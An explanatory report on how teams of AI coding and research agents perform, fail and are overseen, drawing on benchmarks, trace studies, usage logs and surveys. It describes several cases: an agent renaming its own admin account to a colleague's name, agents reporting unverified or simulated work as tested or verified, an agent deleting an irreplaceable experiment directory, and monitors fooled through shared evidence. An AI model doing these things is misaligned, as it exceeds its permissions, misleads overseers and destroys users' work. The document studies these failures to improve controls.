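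Coding is a demanding test because agents have to change code that others depend on. On *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, two agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, puts the loss at nearly half of the agents' capability.

Anthropic tested much larger groups, having 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours with a shared code repository and a forum. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

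The agents' ability to work in a group is therefore improving, though not always in step with their general ability. The games were still bad, because they did not run at a speed people could play and their interfaces were hard to understand. Giving the agents set roles or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference, which suggests that organisation alone will not fix a weak team. The agents may have lacked a sense of what makes a game enjoyable, and adding more agents with the same gap would not help.

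Copies of one model often fail on the same tasks, and they also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of this experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their code branch the same name.

The best evidence for large teams comes from a search for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a set of 15 open-source projects, a forum and the freedom to choose where to look. This coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

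Much of this difference comes from where the agents looked. The independent agents were confined to the core code, and about half of the flaws the coordinated group found lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token, but they had only 12 flaws in common, so using both would find more than using either alone. The coordinated agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to become more valuable. A test that let the independent agents search the same code as the coordinated group, with the same number of tokens, would show how much coordination contributes.

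Teams of agents are well suited to finding flaws, because the others' findings are still valid if one agent misses a flaw, and a separate agent can check each finding before accepting it. Neither advantage applies to building a large program whose parts depend on each other.

### When adding agents pays

Adding agents is most likely to help when a job splits into largely independent parts that can each be checked. Processing forty invoices meets these conditions if the ledger blocks duplicate payments. A single agent is the safer choice for a cash forecast, which does not meet them.

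When there is too much material for one agent to read, the office can make a team's job easier by limiting what agents have to pass to each other. If each agent reports its invoice numbers and totals in a fixed format, an ordinary program can add the totals and look for duplicates, so no agent has to combine forty reports.

Whether a team helps depends as much on why a single agent fails as on how often. Teammates could help an agent that runs out of time to search widely, but if they run the same model, they will probably not get it past a step that the model cannot do. If the agent already succeeds most of the time, a separate check on its work may help more than a discussion among several agents.

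Speed is a separate reason to use a team, since agents working in parallel may finish sooner even if they are no more accurate. A company with a deadline may accept the higher bill, but it should measure the time first, because Wu and colleagues' team of agents was slower than Claude Code.

Any trial should give the single agent a fair chance. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a team's win counts only if the single agent had at least as many resources as the team, and a team's loss counts only if the single agent had no more. The accounts office could copy the books from several past months and have a team of three to five agents close them. It could then give one agent as many tokens as the team used, either for one long attempt or, where the answers can be compared, for several attempts and a vote. If the team still gets more of the books right, the office has a reason to pay for a team.

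## Studies of where failed runs went wrong

A trial like this would show whether a team closes more of the books correctly, but not why it fails on the rest. To find out why, researchers read the traces of failed runs and record what went wrong, which agent was responsible and at which step. This is slow because a trace can have more than a hundred steps, and the mistake may be a false statement that looked reasonable when the agent first wrote it.

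Studies of failed runs can show where faults enter a run and how they spread, but not how often agents make these mistakes in use, because the researchers picked the runs for having failed. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in each of 1,000 runs and then sees evidence of it. The agent acts on the evidence and succeeds in 900 runs, acts on it but still fails in 12, and ignores it and fails in 88. Anyone who reads only the 100 failed runs will find that the agent ignored the evidence in 88% of them, although it did so in only 8.8% of all runs.

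### Fourteen failure modes

The best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Expert annotators built the taxonomy from 150 traces, naming the problems they found and revising the names and definitions as they compared notes. It has 14 failure modes in three groups.

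| Group | Failure modes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 32% |
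| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly | 24% |

Three annotators labelled the same 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the shares in the table come from a language model's labels for the full set of 1,642 traces, so the annotators' agreement is weak evidence that those shares are accurate.

A type of error can be common in failed runs without being a common cause of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 study of agents that carry out investigations, applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With the model gpt-oss-120b, an agent had approved wrong output at some point in 94% of failed runs, but also in 50% of successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%. Wrong approvals were more common in failed runs with both models, but someone who read only those runs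 would overestimate how much wrong approvals matter.

MAST also reflects the systems it was derived from, in which agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of MAST's failure modes (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent never discovering that another has a capability it needs.

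Cemri and colleagues used their findings to try to improve two systems. ChatDev, a team of agents that simulates a software company, had completed eight of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Better prompts raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a redesigned workflow raised it to 13 (40.6%). These gains could partly be chance, and the best version still failed 19 tasks. Results for the other system, AG2, were mixed.

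A label that describes a symptom may not lead to a repair. In one of the MAST traces, a team had to fix a slider in a plotting library. The testing agent ran a script that opened a window, where somebody would have had to move the slider by hand. It reported the problem as resolved and ended with the words "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the test results and closed the task. The MAST labels for this run are disobeying a role and withholding information, and neither shows where the planner mistook an example for a test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harness should accept a claim that something "has been tested" only if it comes with a record of the test, which the planner reads for itself.

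### Naming the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to trace each failure to one agent and one step. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that need web research and file handling. In 126 runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a team of agents designed by hand.

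Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Three expert annotators had to imagine the corrected runs from the logs. This took them 84 hours, or almost half an hour per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Researchers also disagree about which step to look for. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose the accounts office's agent leaves the invoice numbers out of a summary at step 80 and pays the duplicate at step 125. The decisive error is at step 80 under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because a complete summary would have prevented the double payment. The failure step is 125 under the 2026 definition, because the agent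 could still have searched the ledger until then. A developer might respond to an error at step 80 by improving the summaries, and to one at step 125 by making the ledger search compulsory.

Language models were poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. GPT-4o named the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guesses. On logs of more than about 90 steps, accuracy fell to nearly zero. GPT-4o named the agent responsible more often, in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. The models did better at finding patterns across runs, and correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One.

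Training a model to find errors in failed runs can raise its score without making it better at diagnosis. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a benchmark whose makers insert an error into a run and ask a model to find it. In one of the benchmark's agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs found at least 99.7% of the errors. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the share that the same models found fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. A company that buys such a tool should test it on failures that occurred naturally in its own agents' runs.

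### Ninety-five failed runs

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues traced errors from where they entered a run to the damage they did, using 88 runs from Who&When and seven from the MAST traces. For each run, the annotator looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. They then recorded how the error spread, whether anything in the trace contradicted it, whether anyone noticed, and which controls could have caught it.

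Faults occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, or about step six of 33, the median run length for Magentic-One. It then took a median of another two thirds of the run for the failure to appear. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had seen. Ten runs went wrong before the team started work, because the managing agent garbled the question when passing it on.

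In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the fault came before the step human annotators had marked as decisive. Usually the plan already contained a wrong assumption, and the agent only acted on it at the marked step.

The trace contained evidence against the error before the failure in 68 of the 95 runs (72%). In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

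An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses removed the wrong state. For instance, Magentic-One's orchestrator could detect loops, but its new plans typically had the agents try something else without correcting the mistaken assumption behind the loop, so they got stuck again in a different way.

The study recorded no successful repairs partly because of its method. It recorded faults that reached the final failure, so it would have missed any fault that an agent had fully repaired. In 11 runs, the recorded fault came after the step that humans had marked, mostly because the agents had fixed the marked error and then failed for another reason. The finding is therefore better evidence of how repairs fail than of the failure rate.

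Claude, also a language model, annotated the traces, with a separate instance reading each one. Models are unreliable at this work. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that models given the same inputs and definitions can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best model found it in fewer than a third of them. In the 88 Who&When runs, Claude's choice was within one step of the human label 59% of the time, though the two labels follow different definitions and should not always agree. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 late cases by hand but have no figures for agreement between human annotators. The broad pattern of early faults and unused evidence is therefore more trustworthy than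 the label on any one run.

### The agent that renamed its own account

None of the 95 runs changed a system outside the test, so Wang and colleagues took their main example from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. An agent running Amazon's Nova Pro had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server.

The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of searching for Alex Turner, it opened the page for managing users and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed a web address for the repository and another for the company wiki, and ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It then opened a conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository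 URL".

From then on, whenever the harness prompted it to continue, the agent replied that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It gave this reply 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. The agent had copied nothing and started no server, and it left the account renamed.

The evidence was on the screen twice, in the duplicate name and in the name at the top of the conversation. Three simple rules would have helped. The harness could have blocked changes to the user directory, since the task only required reading it. It could have compared the name in the greeting with the recipient's, and it could have stopped the run or called a person after a few identical replies. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would have left the account renamed.

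### Answers that no agent gave

In the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that the orchestrator had crashed after the model provider's content filter, which blocks text it classifies as unsafe, rejected one of its routine requests to the model. The harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

A text search of all 184 Who&When runs found this crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) and in none of the others. The search did not depend on Claude's judgement. The harness supplied an answer in 25 of the 26 crashed runs. Human annotators blamed the orchestrator for four of these 25 failures and another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, for the other 21.

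Some of those labels may be right, because the web agent could have made a serious mistake before the crash. But a developer who trusted them would work on the web agent and not fix the harness, which produces made-up answers when it should report that the run has stopped.

Other studies can miss such failures by design. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) excluded 1,197 of its 5,040 planned coding-agent runs, almost a quarter, because they had ended abnormally or never finished. The cause was usually a problem with the infrastructure or harness. Excluding these runs makes sense in a study of agents' behaviour, but a company that runs agents still has to deal with those failures.

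### Newer models and human annotators

Most of the runs that Wang and colleagues read came from systems built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Two other studies used newer models, had people assign the key labels and included successful runs. Both also found that errors start early and often go unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. Half had passed the point of no return by about step 12, and half showed visible signs of failure by about step 16. The point of no return is judged in hindsight as the step after which the agent did not recover, though it might still have been able to.

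Although signs of failure come so late, Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence in most runs because they defined evidence more broadly, including facts the agent had already read. In 32 of their 68 cases, the evidence was there when the error entered. A checker that compares the agent's claims with what it has read therefore has a chance to act in time, while a harness that waits for an error message may act too late.

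Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and biology, with models from the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini families, among others. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake, though these rates depend on the mix of runs in the collection. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong, but without such feedback they stayed stuck.

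Some successful runs also did harm, which a study of failed runs alone would miss. One agent that passed its test had run out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute.

### Which controls would have helped

For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues' annotator listed every control that could have both detected the error and reached the state the error had corrupted, and found several for most runs.

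| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| Acceptance criteria and limits fixed before the run | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| Rule for ending or escalating a stalled run | 40% |
| Record of the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% |

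In the accounts office, an independent judge would open the delivery record instead of reading the agent's report about it. A fixed criterion might be that no invoice counts as processed until the agent has searched the ledger for its number. The agent would also search the ledger again just before paying, even if its notes described the invoice as new.

The judge has to use different evidence, and a second model reading the same summary may not be enough. Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources instead of votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%.

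Checkpoints come last because a saved copy cannot detect an error. Even if something else had detected it, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so restoring a checkpoint would have brought the fault back. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state.

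These percentages are judgements that Wang and colleagues made from reading traces, and they did not rerun any agent with a control in place. They read only failed runs, so they could not measure how often a judge would have stopped a run that was going well.

Rahman and colleagues tested one control, a small model called Scout that they trained to find mistakes in agents' runs. They used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software repairs in SWE-bench. Scout did better than the much larger models they tried in the same role. The method requires several runs per task and, like voting, works only if the choice is made before any attempt takes effect, as it would be with drafts of a cash forecast.

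## Measurements and surveys of organisations that use agents

Researchers study what happens to a company once agents produce much of its work through records, such as code histories and usage logs, and through surveys and interviews. Traces of failed runs do not show these effects. Most of the records come from software development, where tools log every change. Surveys cover more kinds of work, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to say, while records show what people did.

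### A company that told its developers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

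The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one more day a month, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain that He and colleagues attribute to AI.

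AI may have caused only part of the doubling. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used it more. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, in early 2026, and may reflect better models and automated review, or something unrelated to AI. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.1.

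Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive developers may simply have more work to give an agent. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no spending limits and many new projects. In code projects started before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

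### How the company kept up with review

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by using automated reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

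These percentages understate the change because the total had tripled. For every 100 pull requests before the order, the company later had about 310. People commented on about 65 of those, compared with 39 of the original 100, so they did more careful reviewing than before. But about 99 received no human review, roughly nine times the earlier 11.

After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer between the first human review and a decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. This fits a shortage of reviewers' time better than a rise in faulty code, although AI-written changes may also be more complicated in ways that size does not capture.

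The company as a whole got faster again in early 2026, when the minimum time taken by the slowest tenth of merged changes fell from its 2025 peak of 66 hours. For changes that a person had commented on, this figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the volume of changes rose. The company recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful review, which was still no faster than before the rise.

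Pull requests that undid an earlier change rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level per developer, but their share of all pull requests did not rise because the total grew faster. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, more than new features did, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Someone also has to notice a defect before undoing the change that caused it, which may take longer when nobody has read the code. The data are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they cannot exclude rare serious incidents or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

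### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows work beyond the merged pull request, which is not yet a finished product. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone.

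| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The target in He and colleagues' study counts pull requests, which come between commits and releases, so the company's doubling may correspond to a much smaller increase in finished software.

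Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with work at the current one. If the previous stage produces A times as much and the work done at the current stage stays the same, the current stage's output is multiplied by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3 and means extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

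Suppose θ is one half. If AI doubles the amount of code, output at the next stage rises by 21%. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8, output rises by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if the company also doubles the human effort at the next stage, multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output to about 2.3 times its original level.

If there is a downstream bottleneck of this kind, gains should shrink from stage to stage, work should pile up in front of the scarce resource, and adding people there should help more than adding code. Output would not necessarily stop growing, nor would quality necessarily fall. The scarce resource could be any of several kinds of human work, because between a pull request and a release people review code, choose what to build, try it out with customers and judge when it is ready.

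Factors other than a bottleneck could also explain the numbers. AI tools may use more code to do the same thing, which would inflate the first row of the table. A developer can do more work without joining more projects, and a release can contain more than it used to, so a 30% rise in releases may understate the gain. The estimate of 0.25 depends on the model being right, so it cannot be used to confirm the model.

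Some of the limit may lie outside the companies that write software. Demirer and colleagues found a sharp rise in new apps on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a milder one on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. People's total use of new apps during the apps' first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them, a problem that hiring more code reviewers would do little to solve.

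### How long agents run before someone steps in

Code histories show how people review an agent's work after it finishes, and usage logs also show what people do while it runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, from the user's prompt until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users joined.

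Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but not every interruption means that the user spotted a mistake. In 17% of cases, the user stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

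*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports independent data from almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 public code projects. The longest turns lasted almost an hour and users interrupted 4.5% of turns, both close to Anthropic's results. After the agent had stopped, users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in a further 45.7% of turns. A count of interruptions would therefore miss about nine tenths of users' objections.

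Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in commits, and users deleted about 30% before committing it. The share that was committed was higher, at 65%, in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the committed code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Their security scans give some support to the second explanation, as they found 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line in those sessions as in code written by people.

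These developers chose to install a logging tool and publish their sessions, so they are probably not typical. According to *AgentLogs* (2026), which describes a larger set of logs, this method also over-represents successful sessions, because developers have to commit the records. If so, the true share of discarded code is higher than Baumann and colleagues' figure.

Findings from the two sets of logs differ on how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked, even though about 69% of their data came from Claude Code. Differences in the kind of user and the definition of a question may both contribute to this gap. A company cannot count on agents to stop when they are unsure.

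### What an approval is worth

A high approval rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. A careful reviewer would approve about as many if nearly all the actions were safe. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they did not approve everything. But people also reject plans for reasons of taste, which seldom apply to routine commands such as listing files.

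An Anthropic experiment gives more direct evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the kind of decline that Turan assumed in the model. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and developers may well be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic was also comparing the testers with an automated check that it wanted customers to adopt.

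In August 2026, Anthropic made that check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users can still choose to approve each action, but most new sessions on those plans probably now run without this step. Older figures on how often people approve agents' actions may therefore describe a disappearing practice.

### What builders of agents reported in 2025

Logs from coding tools contain little information about agents in banks or hospitals. The best-known source on those agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey along with interviews on 20 systems. It found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their output.

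These percentages are less precise than 306 survey responses would allow, because the analysis covers only the 86 systems in use or in a pilot, and people could skip any question. For a random sample of 86, the margin of error on the 68% would be about ten percentage points either way. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, a summit, a meetup and an online course, so the sample was not random. They recommend treating the results as evidence of how builders work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

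They collected the answers between April and November 2025, when the teams they interviewed were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Newer logs imply that many agents now exceed the ten-step maximum that most builders reported. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, whereas the survey asked for the most steps an agent takes. Some prompts set off more than 100 actions, and the study left out runs with no user present, which may well be longer.

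People are also delegating longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A language model estimated the task lengths, so the trend is more reliable than the share itself. The ten-step figure is probably out of date for coding. Nobody has repeated the survey, so it is unknown whether the figure is also out of date for an agent that prepares insurance claims.

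The reasons people gave in the interviews may stay relevant longer than the numbers. Teams accepted a less capable agent in exchange for more control. They often released it to their own staff first, where mistakes were less serious and someone was around to notice them. Some kept an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke workflows they had built around the old one's behaviour. An accounts office could have all of these reasons to limit an agent's autonomy, however good the latest model is.

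### The work of oversight

In a survey, "human evaluation" can mean anything from reading the output closely to clicking a button. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversaw agents. They found four kinds of work: setting limits and instructions before giving the agent a task, working out a plan with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Much of the oversight therefore took place before the agent had done anything that a code history would record.

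Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions is consistent with this account. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. They also rejected plans far more often than individual actions. Reading a plan takes much less time than reading the resulting code, and it lets the developer catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the plan often already contained the wrong assumption.

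However, a good plan does not prevent mistakes in carrying it out, and the developers took shortcuts when checking for them. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports from the same interviews that others treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. Both habits save time and usually work, but tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and an agent can depart from its plan without reporting it. The equivalent in the accounts office would be to approve a sensible procedure for matching invoices and then never open a delivery record.

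All 17 developers were regular users, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Interviews with so few people can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble, which seems likely, but they did not interview any.

### Surveys of what companies will allow

Surveys of companies' plans are weaker evidence than records of what they do. In August 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat asked its readers and panel members whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents already allowed some such changes or were building towards allowing them within a year. The figure was 75% in July.

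The 56% combines 32% who already allowed such changes in certain low-risk cases with 24% who intended to. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. The August survey had 140 respondents, about one in six of whom worked at organisations with no autonomous agents. More respondents than in July had the final say on buying AI products, but within that group the share who allowed or intended to allow such changes fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

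The change in who answered may still explain much of the fall. Separate groups of volunteers answered the two surveys, and companies seldom reverse their engineering plans within a month. Only a repeat survey of the same companies could show whether they had become more cautious. Plumb does not claim that the result holds for all companies or that the data show a cause.

Among August respondents whose organisations tested AI systems before release, 61% recalled at least one system in the past year that had passed those tests and then caused a failure for customers. That is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but the figure doesn't measure how often systems fail, because a company that released 200 systems and had trouble with one would count the same as a company whose only system failed.

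Forecasts of cancelled projects deserve still less weight. In June 2025, the consultancy Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. This is a forecast for a date still a year away, though people often repeat it as a measured failure rate. Even if it comes true, it will be hard to interpret, because a company that tries five inexpensive pilots and keeps the best two may be very satisfied despite cancelling 60% of its projects.

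### Whether review is now the main limit

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Their data support the narrower claim that review was the main limit on how much code people examined, but not on how much the company merged. Careful review did not keep pace, but the company still doubled its output because it let a growing share of changes through without it. A firm that must have a person check every change, for legal or safety reasons, could not have done this, and its output might have stopped growing much sooner.

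This also explains why surveys and records seem to conflict. Managers can truthfully report that people review the agents' work while the records show approvals without comments. At He and colleagues' company, managers surveyed in April 2026 could truthfully have said that people still reviewed most changes, although people were commenting on about one in five.

Outside the leading companies, most users' agents probably don't yet produce work faster than people can review it. In one week of June 2026, Johnston and colleagues found that 67% of Codex users with organisational accounts never had two agents running at once. At OpenAI, the figure was only 11%, and 29% had at least five agents running at once at some point in the week. A person with one agent, which stops after a minute or so, can usually read what it has done. That person is more likely to be held back by the quality of the work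 or by the agent's lack of access to the right files. The builders in Pan and colleagues' survey named reliability as their main difficulty, and the code that users threw away in Baumann and colleagues' sessions also suggests that quality is a limit.

Reliability and review are hard to separate, because people have to review an agent's work only to the extent that they can't trust it. A more reliable agent would shorten the review queue, as would another reviewer. Review will become the main limit at more companies if they add agents faster than agents improve, but if agents improve faster, it may stop being the limit even at companies like He and colleagues'.

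A company could test whether review is its bottleneck by giving extra reviewers to some randomly chosen teams. If it is, those teams should release noticeably more software than the others, at the same quality. If their review queues shrink but releases do not rise, something else is limiting releases, perhaps deciding what to build or finding customers. None of these studies ran such an experiment.

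An accounts office can work out roughly where invoices are delayed by recording when each one enters and leaves every stage. Suppose the agent matches an invoice in two minutes, the clerk's approval takes a day and the supplier's reply to a query takes a week. A second clerk would then speed up the invoices that match, but not the ones in dispute. The office should also record how many approvals the clerk makes without opening a document, since the queue could be short only because the clerk has stopped reading the documents.

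## Case reports: large agent projects and accidents

Case reports can show how a company organised one large project or why a particular agent did harm, details that averages over many developers rarely reveal. But a single case can only prove that something is possible, such as a team of agents building a working compiler or an agent deleting a customer's database. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the similar projects that failed or the similar agents that did no damage.

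The builders of five large projects have published figures on their size.

| Project | Agents at once | Duration | Reported use or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system (2025) | A lead agent and often 3 to 5 others | Minutes per question | About 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Cursor's web browser (early 2026) | Several hundred at peak | One week | 10 million tool calls |
| Anthropic's C compiler (early 2026) | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
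| Computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (August 2026) | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution (September 2026) | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for a computer-checked version | About 130 billion output tokens |

### Dividing a research question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product that answers questions by searching the web and a customer's files. Its orchestrator, called the lead agent, divides the research among subagents that search in parallel. Early versions started 50 subagents for a simple query, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The lead agent also gave subagents instructions that were too short. When it told them only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the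 supply chains of 2025.

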